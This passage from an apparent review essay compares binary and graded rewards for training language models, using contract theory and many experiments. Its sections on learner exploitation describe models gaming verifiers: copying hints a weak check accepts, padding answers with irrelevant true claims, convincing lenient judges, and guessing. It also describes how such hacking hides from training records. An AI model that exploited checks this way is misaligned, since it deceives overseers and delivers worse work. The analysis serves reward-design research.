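With the smaller judge, the gain from graded rewards ranged from about 1 to 12 points, depending only on the checklist. A bad judge could remove the gain entirely. When the untrained Command R7B marked DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained model scored 73.8, no better than before. All of these rewards were graded, so it is not enough for a reward to distinguish between failures.

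The other studies support the same conclusion. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's verdict did not reliably beat the verdict alone, but HERO's method of ranking responses separately within passes and failures did. Edit distance rewarded sentences of the right length and barely penalized small mistakes in the quotation. The three-level reward for translations did not distinguish luck from quality. The grades worked well in document reconstruction. On held-out documents, the share of gaps filled rose first, followed by the share of perfect reconstructions.

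Graded rewards can help even when the grades are inaccurate. The FlowFree reward gave its largest weight, 35%, to leaving the original dots in place, which a video can do without solving the puzzle, yet success tripled. Edit distance helped two models despite its faults. A rough grade may be good enough when the model would otherwise get almost no signal, but the grade needs to be more accurate as the model improves.

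None of these studies tested the link as directly as Li and colleagues did for code, by measuring whether updates from failed answers made a correct answer more probable. Tao and colleagues came closest. In groups with both passing and failing answers, their reward model ranked a passing answer above a failing one about 79% of the time on average, but it was close to chance in about one group in seven. This doesn't measure the ranking among failed answers, which HERO's rewards depend on. A model that separates right answers from wrong ones may still be bad at identifying which wrong answer is closer to right.

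### How far the results can be compared

Zhu and colleagues measured success on the kind of puzzle the model had practised, Clay and colleagues on the same problem it had practised, and Xiao and colleagues on a benchmark of different tasks. A gain of 80 points on one memorized problem therefore cannot be compared directly with a gain of 3 points on a broad test. The direction of the effect is easier to compare, so the main evidence comes from comparisons within each study.

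The amount of tuning also differed. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates for each setting and reported the best result, which makes the comparison fair to the pass-fail reward. HERO has more settings to tune than the methods it was compared with, including the width of the two ranges, which Tao and colleagues set to 0.05 or 0.1 depending on the training problems. Their hard-to-check problems were those on which a generated answer had failed the check, so some were probably hard to solve rather than hard to check. The effect of rare success therefore can't be separated from that of a faulty verifier.

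Most of the figures come from single training runs, and none of the trained models had more than about 8 billion parameters. Partial credit may help a larger model less if it often succeeds from the start, although its developers will also give it harder problems.

Researchers may also have worked harder on the reward they were proposing. The studies that introduced a graded reward generally found it better, and the one that introduced a binary reward, R3S, found that reward better. This makes the exceptions especially informative. Two studies that proposed graded rewards reported no advantage for them in some comparisons. Zhu and colleagues reported that a binary reward did as well as a graded one on mazes, and Dash and colleagues reported that a single verdict from a strong judge did as well as a checklist.

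## How learners exploit each kind of signal

A higher score doesn't always mean better work. Some of the pharmaceutical salespeople improved one month's figures by bringing forward orders from the next. A model in training can also earn more reward without getting better at its task, by giving answers that score well for some other reason. Binary and graded rewards both allow this, but they tend to encourage different faults.

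### Work that nobody measures

*Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the standard economic account of the problem. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

In the model, an agent divides his attention among several tasks and minds only how much he gives in total. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. One of the paper's examples is a home renovation contractor. The homeowner can measure how quickly the contractor works but not how carefully. Suppose the contractor will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and a day with *c* hours of attention to care and *s* hours to speed is worth *c* × (4 + *s*) to the homeowner.

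| Contract | Hours on care | Hours on speed | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, hours divided as the homeowner asks | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Fixed wage plus a small payment for speed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Payment for speed large enough to draw a 12-hour day | 0 | 12 | 0 |

An hour spent on care takes the contractor as much effort as an hour spent on speed but earns him nothing, so even a small payment for speed leads him to neglect care entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract in such a case is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The example is extreme because careless work is worth nothing. More generally, they show that paying for one task becomes less attractive as competing tasks become harder to measure. Carroll's argument for linear contracts doesn't apply here, because it requires the agent to get a share of the principal's actual earnings,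 and this contractor gets a share of a proxy.

The probabilities of all a language model's possible answers to a question must add up to 1, so when training makes one kind of answer more probable, others must become less so. If a flawed answer receives the same reward as a good one, it can gain probability from good answers as well as from failed ones.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

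The obvious danger of a binary reward is a check that accepts wrong answers. A verifier's random mistakes partly cancel out over training, but a weak test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the damage in an experiment with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one version, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's original tests, usually about three. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and kept everything else the same.

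The average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the small suite. But on 292 new problems, scored with the larger suites, the model trained with the larger suite was ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptable, and the result was well within that margin.

The untrained model's programs helped predict which problems would yield undeserved rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from this model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 problems with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training also failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% had real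 bugs (the margin of error runs from 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests.

Training doesn't seem to have taught the model to exploit the weak tests. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. On one problem, the model produced 55 wrong programs that passed, and no two were the same. Untrained models made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 problems Zhang checked, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' undeserved passes as among the trained models'.

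Undeserved rewards were distributed similarly in two other models with about 1 billion parameters each. Larger models or longer training might give different results. On new problems with weak original tests, the model trained with the larger suite scored 1.6 points higher, but Zhang had not planned this analysis, and five problems accounted for most of the difference.

### When accepted errors take over

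Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when rewarding accepted errors reduces correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *G* stand for correct answers, *H* for accepted errors and *N* for rejected answers, with probabilities *p*_G, *p*_H and *p*_N. The acceptance rate is *p* = *p*_G + *p*_H, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If training follows the average reward exactly, in very small steps, the balance between accepted errors and correct answers changes at the rate

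$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2\right]$$

Each *s̄* is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that kind of answer more probable. The first term in the brackets is positive if making correct answers more probable relative to rejected ones also makes errors more probable relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows as errors make up a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts.

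The simplest case is a model that can give only three answers, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The brackets then reduce to 2*q* − 1, so whichever of the two accepted answers starts out more common extends its lead over the other. Suppose the model is correct 20% of the time, makes an accepted error 30% of the time and fails the check otherwise. Both accepted answers become more common at first, but the error's frequency grows about twice as fast. Later, the correct answer becomes rarer and almost disappears. The reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss this decline.

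In a real model, different kinds of answer share parameters, so errors can take over even when they start as a smaller share of accepted answers. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, errors made up 30% of accepted answers at the start, and correctness rose and then fell. When errors started at 10%, correctness and reward both rose.

The researchers also prove that the developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose two tasks have the same prompts and verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one task and half are wrong in the other. The model, scores and updates would be the same in both, so no analysis of them could distinguish the tasks. The developer needs other information about correctness, such as results from a second test suite or the judgment of a person who reads the answers.

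They then tried this on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

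Audits reversed this. The researchers revealed whether some accepted answers were actually correct and added a correction that made the known errors less probable. They removed any part of the correction that would have slowed the rise in the acceptance rate, so the probability taken from errors went to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

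This experiment turned out far worse than Zhang's, and the kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each reward for it made copying more likely everywhere. The errors that MBPP's tests missed were mostly unrelated bugs, and rewarding one bug does little to encourage another. Moya and colleagues had also made the shortcut as common as the correct method before reinforcement learning began. The two results suggest that developers should worry more about wrongly rewarded answers that all use one shortcut than about the same number of scattered mistakes.

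### A reward for guessing

A binary reward can encourage bad answers even when the verifier never makes a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that if a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. They asked a language model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

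The remedy, long used in school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. "I don't know" always earns 0, so for answering to score better on average only when the model is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer must lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The table gives the average score for an answer at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
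|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

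The same incentive to guess exists in training, but a student can work out before the exam that guessing raises the expected score, whereas GRPO reinforces guessing only after a sampled guess succeeds. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two admissions that it doesn't know. Under the binary reward, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and everything else gets −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the lucky guess gets +2.12, each admission +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. Without the lucky guess, the binary reward would have taught the model nothing, but the penalty would still have favored the admissions.

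*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of training by giving a separate reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is and reward it for being right about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was

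$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. In general, an honest model earns the square of its chance of being right, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

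Adding a measure of forecasts to a reward for correct answers can sometimes favor deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score can do this because its penalty for a mistake has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average by giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

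Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the necessary passages so that the model couldn't always know the answer. Accuracy was 63.0% with the binary reward and 62.1% with the combined reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 with the binary reward and 0.03 with the combined one. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have a gap of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with the binary reward, worse than the untrained model's 0.40, and 0.21 with the combined reward. Later work, such as *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), uses the Brier reward as a baseline for other ways of training a model to express uncertainty.

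The combined reward is graded, but it needs no extra checking because the verifier still only marks answers right or wrong. It also avoids the usual problem with partial credit, since a learner provably cannot raise its average reward by reporting false confidence or deliberately giving a worse answer.

The opposite mistake is to reward caution too much. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a language model as a judge to compare each response with web pages on the topic. A response scored 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so no answer could score higher than "I don't know". After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in a trivia test, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. The model kept answering mainly because it was penalized for drifting from its original behavior. When that penalty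 was too weak, it wrote very short, uninformative responses.

### Credit for safe filler

Graded rewards for factual accuracy tend to encourage a different fault, which is padding answers with true but irrelevant claims. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, six of them true, and its reward is the share of claims that are true. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.8, though the four false claims remain. Similarly, the program that multiplied a whole grid of numbers together and passed 84% of its tests earned credit from the easy part of the task.

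Chen and colleagues compared their binary reward with two graded ones. VeriScore splits a response into claims and rewards the share that the documents support. The other reward is a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, including AlpacaEval, which measures how well the model answers ordinary requests.

| Reward in training | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
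|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The difference in short answers arose partly because "I don't know" received full marks. In long responses, the models trained with the two factual rewards were almost equally truthful, but the graded reward lowered general quality by 12.5 points. The model trained with it had learned to add irrelevant facts and make vague statements that were hard to get wrong. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the same fault in another graded reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in both training runs.

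Filler makes a response less likely to pass under the binary reward, because each added claim could be false. If every claim has a 90% chance of being true, a response with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with ten passes 35%. This favors short responses, and a response can also be too short. On biographies, however, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

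### Rubrics and what they leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied graded rewards on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question came with a rubric, and a judge decided which criteria a response met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models from different companies graded the responses again. The researchers took the criteria for which Qwen had just started to earn credit and counted how many all three frontier models judged unmet.

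With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. In the largest group of mistakes, 36%, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them. Each criterion is a small pass-fail check, so a graded reward can contain many of the same wrongly accepted answers as a binary one.

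Problems remained even with a better judge. On the medical questions, the three frontier models chose the response from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

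This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for accuracy or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the language model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The contractor neglected care because he was paid only for speed, and the rubrics similarly rewarded coverage. The comparison is limited because the judges without a rubric are also language models with their own biases, and each setting had only one training run.

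### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

Pass-fail rewards, like graded ones, can teach a model to please its judge, as Zhou (2026) shows in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the required answer format left little room for reasoning.

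When Zhou instead trained the model on exact matches with the known answers, the judge's pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The problem therefore came from the judge, not from training on binary verdicts itself. Other judges were little better. Even a panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers.

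Making the judge solve the problem before it used the answer in front of it cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. Zhou also notes that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, so the gap has less room to grow when the model is usually right. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 84% accuracy, the gap was under 9 points. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that such judges are easy to exploit on school mathematics, and that the answers that do so are ordinary wrong solutions.

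A model will not necessarily find a judge's worst weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose predicting which weakness it will find first by multiplying how often the model produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Each training step in their experiments used 256 answers. At that size, a kind of bad answer that the model gives 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. Another kind that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 6.1, so training should reinforce it first.

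They tested this on 14 kinds of answer that have no real content but that language-model judges sometimes accept. Models rarely give such answers, so in most runs the researchers first trained the model to produce them occasionally. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit one kind. The prediction was right all 12 times, while a prediction based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right 6 times. Training can reinforce only what the model already does, whereas a dishonest worker who knew the rules would look for the most profitable loophole.

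Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On these problems, an accepted bad answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A binary reward is therefore most vulnerable to exploitation on problems where honest successes are rare, which is also where it gives the weakest signal.

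### Which is safer for the same cost of checking

Partial credit is easier to exploit gradually than a binary check. Each irrelevant fact adds a little to a graded reward, so training can lead to a padded response in small steps. To exploit a binary check, the model has to produce a complete wrong answer that passes. Progress toward such an answer earns nothing, but the answer itself earns full marks.

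The two faults also look different to a developer. When a model settles for partial credit, its average reward often stops short of the maximum, which is a warning the developer can see. For the model that never gave the right answer to the competition problem, the average stopped at about 0.6. But the model that copied hints was accepted 99.4% of the time, and its training record looked the same as a successful model's.

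Few experiments have held the effort of checking constant. Chen and colleagues came closest when they had the same language model rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict. The model in training learned to write in a style that the judge rated highly, but it had not done so with the binary reward. This supports the binary reward, but the number of possible scores doesn't fully explain its advantage. When they turned VeriScore into a pass-fail reward by setting a threshold of one half, the reward remained sensitive to style and general quality still suffered. Their binary check worked better partly because it looked for any contradiction in the response as a whole.

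It was also two to four times as fast as checking claims one by one. A binary check can save time on code too, because it can stop at the first failure, whereas a pass rate requires the result of every test. If a program fails 20 of 100 tests and they run in random order, the first failure comes after about five tests on average. A developer could spend the time saved on more tests or on auditing accepted programs.

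Splitting the check into parts can still be worth the extra cost when a judge is bad at overall verdicts, as the smaller judge was in Dash and colleagues' study. For the same money, a binary reward seems safer when the check is strict and the model sometimes passes it without exploiting a flaw. When such passes are very rare, partial credit may be worth its risks, because most of the rewards from a flawed binary check would come from exploiting the flaw.

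## Effort measured in tokens

Besides paying to check answers, the developer pays for every token a model writes in training, a cost the model does not bear. Contract theory assumes that the agent dislikes effort himself, so he stops when the reward for a little more no longer makes up for it. A model in training has no such stopping point unless the reward deducts something for length. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) describes every token within the length limit as free.

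### An agent that pays for its tokens

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson study an agent that does have to pay. It answers questions for a principal, and secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. The principal sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the agent a share of their value. Accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

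$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

Here *x* is the number of tokens per question, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, in percentage points, and *k* sets how fast it gets there. Each percentage point is worth 1 to the principal, the agent's share is α, and each token costs the agent *c*. The agent gains most by spending

$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\left(\frac{\alpha M k}{c}\right)$$

Sreenivas and Larson estimate that *M* is 82 and *k* is 0.00473 for the small model Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, and they set *c* at 0.02. The first token adds *Mk*, or about 0.39 points of accuracy. If the agent's share is below *c*/(*Mk*), about 5.2%, its part of that gain is less than *c*, so it uses no tokens. Above this minimum, each doubling of the share adds about 147 tokens.

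In practice, the model also has to write about 177 tokens before it gets anything right. These cost the agent 3.54 per question, which raises the minimum share to about 15%. At that share, spending jumps from zero to about 400 tokens. The table includes the 177 tokens and assumes the agent has only this model.

| Agent's share | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Agent's net gain | Principal keeps |
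|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 403 | 53.8% | 0.02 | 45.7 |
| 22.7% | 490 | 63.4% | 4.6 | 49.0 |
| 50% | 657 | 73.5% | 23.6 | 36.8 |
| 100% | 804 | 77.8% | 61.7 | 0 |

The principal does best with a share of 22.7%, which is the square root of 5.2%. A small share is enough to get most of the accuracy, and raising it to gain the last few points would cost the principal more than they are worth.

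The researchers measured the curve by letting the model answer 2,962 problems and counting how many correct answers it had finished within *x* tokens. The curve should be read with some caution, because it mainly shows that some problems take longer than others, and a model that knew its budget might write more briefly.

They also tested whether an agent could find the best choice by trial and error. The theory predicts that an agent with a cheaper 1-billion-parameter model available will switch to the larger model at a share of about 37%, and a learning algorithm switched at 41%. Three much larger language models did less well when given the terms and recent results in a prompt and told to maximize profit. They mostly moved towards the better model as the share rose, but all three spent fewer tokens than the formula recommends.

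### A threshold for the same agent

Sreenivas and Larson consider adding a flat payment, which does not change how many tokens the agent spends. They do not consider a threshold, so the following calculations add one to their example.

A bonus for each correct answer is the same as a share of the value, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A bonus differs from a share when the principal sets a threshold for a batch of questions. Suppose the agent earns 15 per question if it gets at least a certain number right out of 16, and nothing otherwise.

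| Contract | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 22.7% | 490 | 63.4% | 14.4 | 49.0 |
| 15 for at least 10 right out of 16 | 585 | 70% | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| 15 for at least 11 right out of 16 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 16.1 for 77.8% right in a very large batch | 804 | 77.8% | 16.1 | 61.7 |

As with sales quotas, a well-placed threshold draws more effort for less money. But if the threshold requires one more correct answer, the agent gives up, because the expected payment wouldn't cover the cost of the tokens, however many it used. In a very large batch, luck averages out, so the principal can pay exactly what the efficient number of tokens costs. The agent then does equally well whether it works or not, so even a slight error in the target or the payment could leave the principal with nothing.

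### How answers grow when tokens are free

With a cost of zero, the formula has no finite answer, because more tokens would always add a little accuracy. But a model in training does not solve for the best length. Its length changes when length goes together with reward. Suppose each small update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Under a binary reward, average length on a problem then changes in proportion to

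$$p(1-p)\,(L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where *p* is the success rate and the two *L*s are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers. Answers grow if the correct ones are longer, and shrink if they are shorter. Under a graded reward, length follows the covariance between length and score instead. Answers can then grow because longer ones collect more partial credit, even if none of them is fully correct.

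Longer answers seem to have succeeded more often for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers grew throughout training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when the developers doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The old limit had probably been cutting some answers short.

GRPO's bias towards longer responses may explain part of such growth. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to a step that divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer, whether or not more thinking would help. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. They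 also found this division in five popular implementations of the older method PPO, whose formula does not call for it.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which also leaves out this division. Both runs trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a binary reward. At first, answers got longer as the reward rose in both runs. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and reached similar accuracy. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems.

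This suggests that only some of the growth was useful, but it doesn't give the proportion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than the model it was trained from, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

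Other evidence links wrong answers to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one that learned only from correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO.

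Models do not always write long answers when length is not penalized. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions about sound. When it trained on outcomes alone, its responses shrank almost to nothing, because it could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), rewarding length directly made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same.

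### Charging for length

A plain binary reward doesn't depend on an answer's length, but a developer can deduct a little reward for each token. The model may then learn to give up on hard problems where all its answers fail. Suppose four answers to a problem are all wrong and have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a deduction, this group gives GRPO no training signal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so any deduction per token, however small, gives the answers advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training pushes the model towards the shortest wrong answer.

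Consistent with this concern, *Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favoring shorter answers drastically reduced both length and accuracy. The developers then rewarded brevity only in correct answers, and made the reward fall slightly for answers a little longer than the group's median. Penalizing searches and other tool calls works similarly. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), deducting 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 6.83 calls to 2.77, with comparable accuracy.

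Penalizing length is easier with a binary reward. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that all correct answers get the same reward, so length can break ties between them without affecting which answers count as good. With graded rewards, a length penalty can reverse the order. If an answer that scores 0.9 has 4,000 tokens and one that scores 0.8 has 1,000, a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens lowers their scores to 0.70 and 0.75. The paper proposes using quality alone to decide which answers training encourages, and encouraging the shorter ones among them more strongly.

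A tight token limit can greatly reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested several token budgets, with a penalty for exceeding them, on decisions that require calculation. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the model's reasoning and reduced accuracy to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% with no penalty. Without the penalty, however, about a third of the answers were unfinished when they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth under a budget of 3,072.

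Some developers set a token budget rather than a fixed penalty for length. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training to keep average length near a target. With targets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, it kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model near the target while largely preserving the reward. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* uses no length penalty. The model has to solve several problems within one limit, such as three problems in 5,120 tokens, so a long answer to the first leaves less room for the others. The paper reports that this worked substantially better than explicit penalties, and that the model also wrote efficiently when later given a single problem.

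*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a publicly available model trained with a penalty for each token. During training, each prompt included an effort level between 1 and 100, and a higher level meant a lower penalty per token. The developers compared answers only with others at the same level. Like Sreenivas and Larson, they assume that the benefit of another token shrinks exponentially, so the best length depends on the logarithm of the penalty. They therefore made the penalty fall exponentially with the effort level, which should make length rise roughly linearly.

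Raising the level from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long across eight benchmarks. On very hard mathematics problems from MathArena Apex, average length rose from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where the model was already close to its ceiling, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. On programming tasks with many steps, the same model worked longer at higher levels, but its success rate sometimes fell as the level rose.

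Such dips are a problem for the theory, in which accuracy levels off but never falls. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the highest effort setting reduced accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of eight models, found that higher effort often raised overall success but failed some tasks that lower effort solved. More tokens therefore do not always mean more useful effort.

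### Does partial credit make a model work longer?

If each token carries a penalty, either reward could in theory draw more tokens. Suppose the chance of a fully correct program is 0.8 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/1000)) after *x* tokens, while the share of tests passed rises faster, as 0.95 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/300)). With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best length is about 2,080 tokens under the binary reward and 1,040 under the pass-rate reward. Partial credit makes it worth stopping once the easy tests pass, so the chance of a fully correct program is 52% under the pass-rate reward, compared with 70% under the binary reward.

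On a much harder problem, the order reverses. If the chance of full success cannot exceed 5% and rises as slowly as before, the binary reward does not justify even one token. Partial credit that rises at the same rate towards 0.5 would justify about 1,600 tokens.

No experiment on mathematics or code seems to have changed only how finely the reward grades answers and then measured how long the model worked. Li and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of pass-fail and graded rewards, but they judged the rewards by how many programming problems the models solved.

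The closest evidence comes from models that search for information before they answer a question. Their developers often choose between exact match, which is binary, and F1, a graded score that rewards words shared with the correct answer and penalizes extra ones. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B. Training with F1 led to longer responses and better final results than training with exact match.

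*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also found that answers were about 18% longer with F1 early in training, but the final answers were only two or three words or tokens long, so the difference is weak evidence of how hard the model worked. The model trained with F1 was less stable and scored lower than the one trained with exact match, even on F1.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the opposite effect on length. In preliminary experiments, a reward described as exact match led the model to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, and the developers switched to F1 to stop this. A strict match would reject such answers, so the check was presumably more lenient than its name suggests. The three studies show no consistent effect on length. Whether a binary check accepts padding may affect length more than whether the reward is binary or graded.

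In the audio study, responses no longer shrank once the developers added graded scores for the quality of the reasoning. They grew until training became unstable when there was no penalty for length, and stayed steady when there was one. This comparison is also indirect, because the graded reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, and the binary reward had ignored the reasoning.

That difference also affects how often a model uses tools. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers using outside tools. When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it stopped using the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less well. Adding a reward for choosing the right tool prevented this. In the tool-overuse study, rewarding only correct answers led to many unnecessary tool calls. Rewarding only the outcome can therefore lead to too much work or too little, depending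 on which habits happened to go with success during training.

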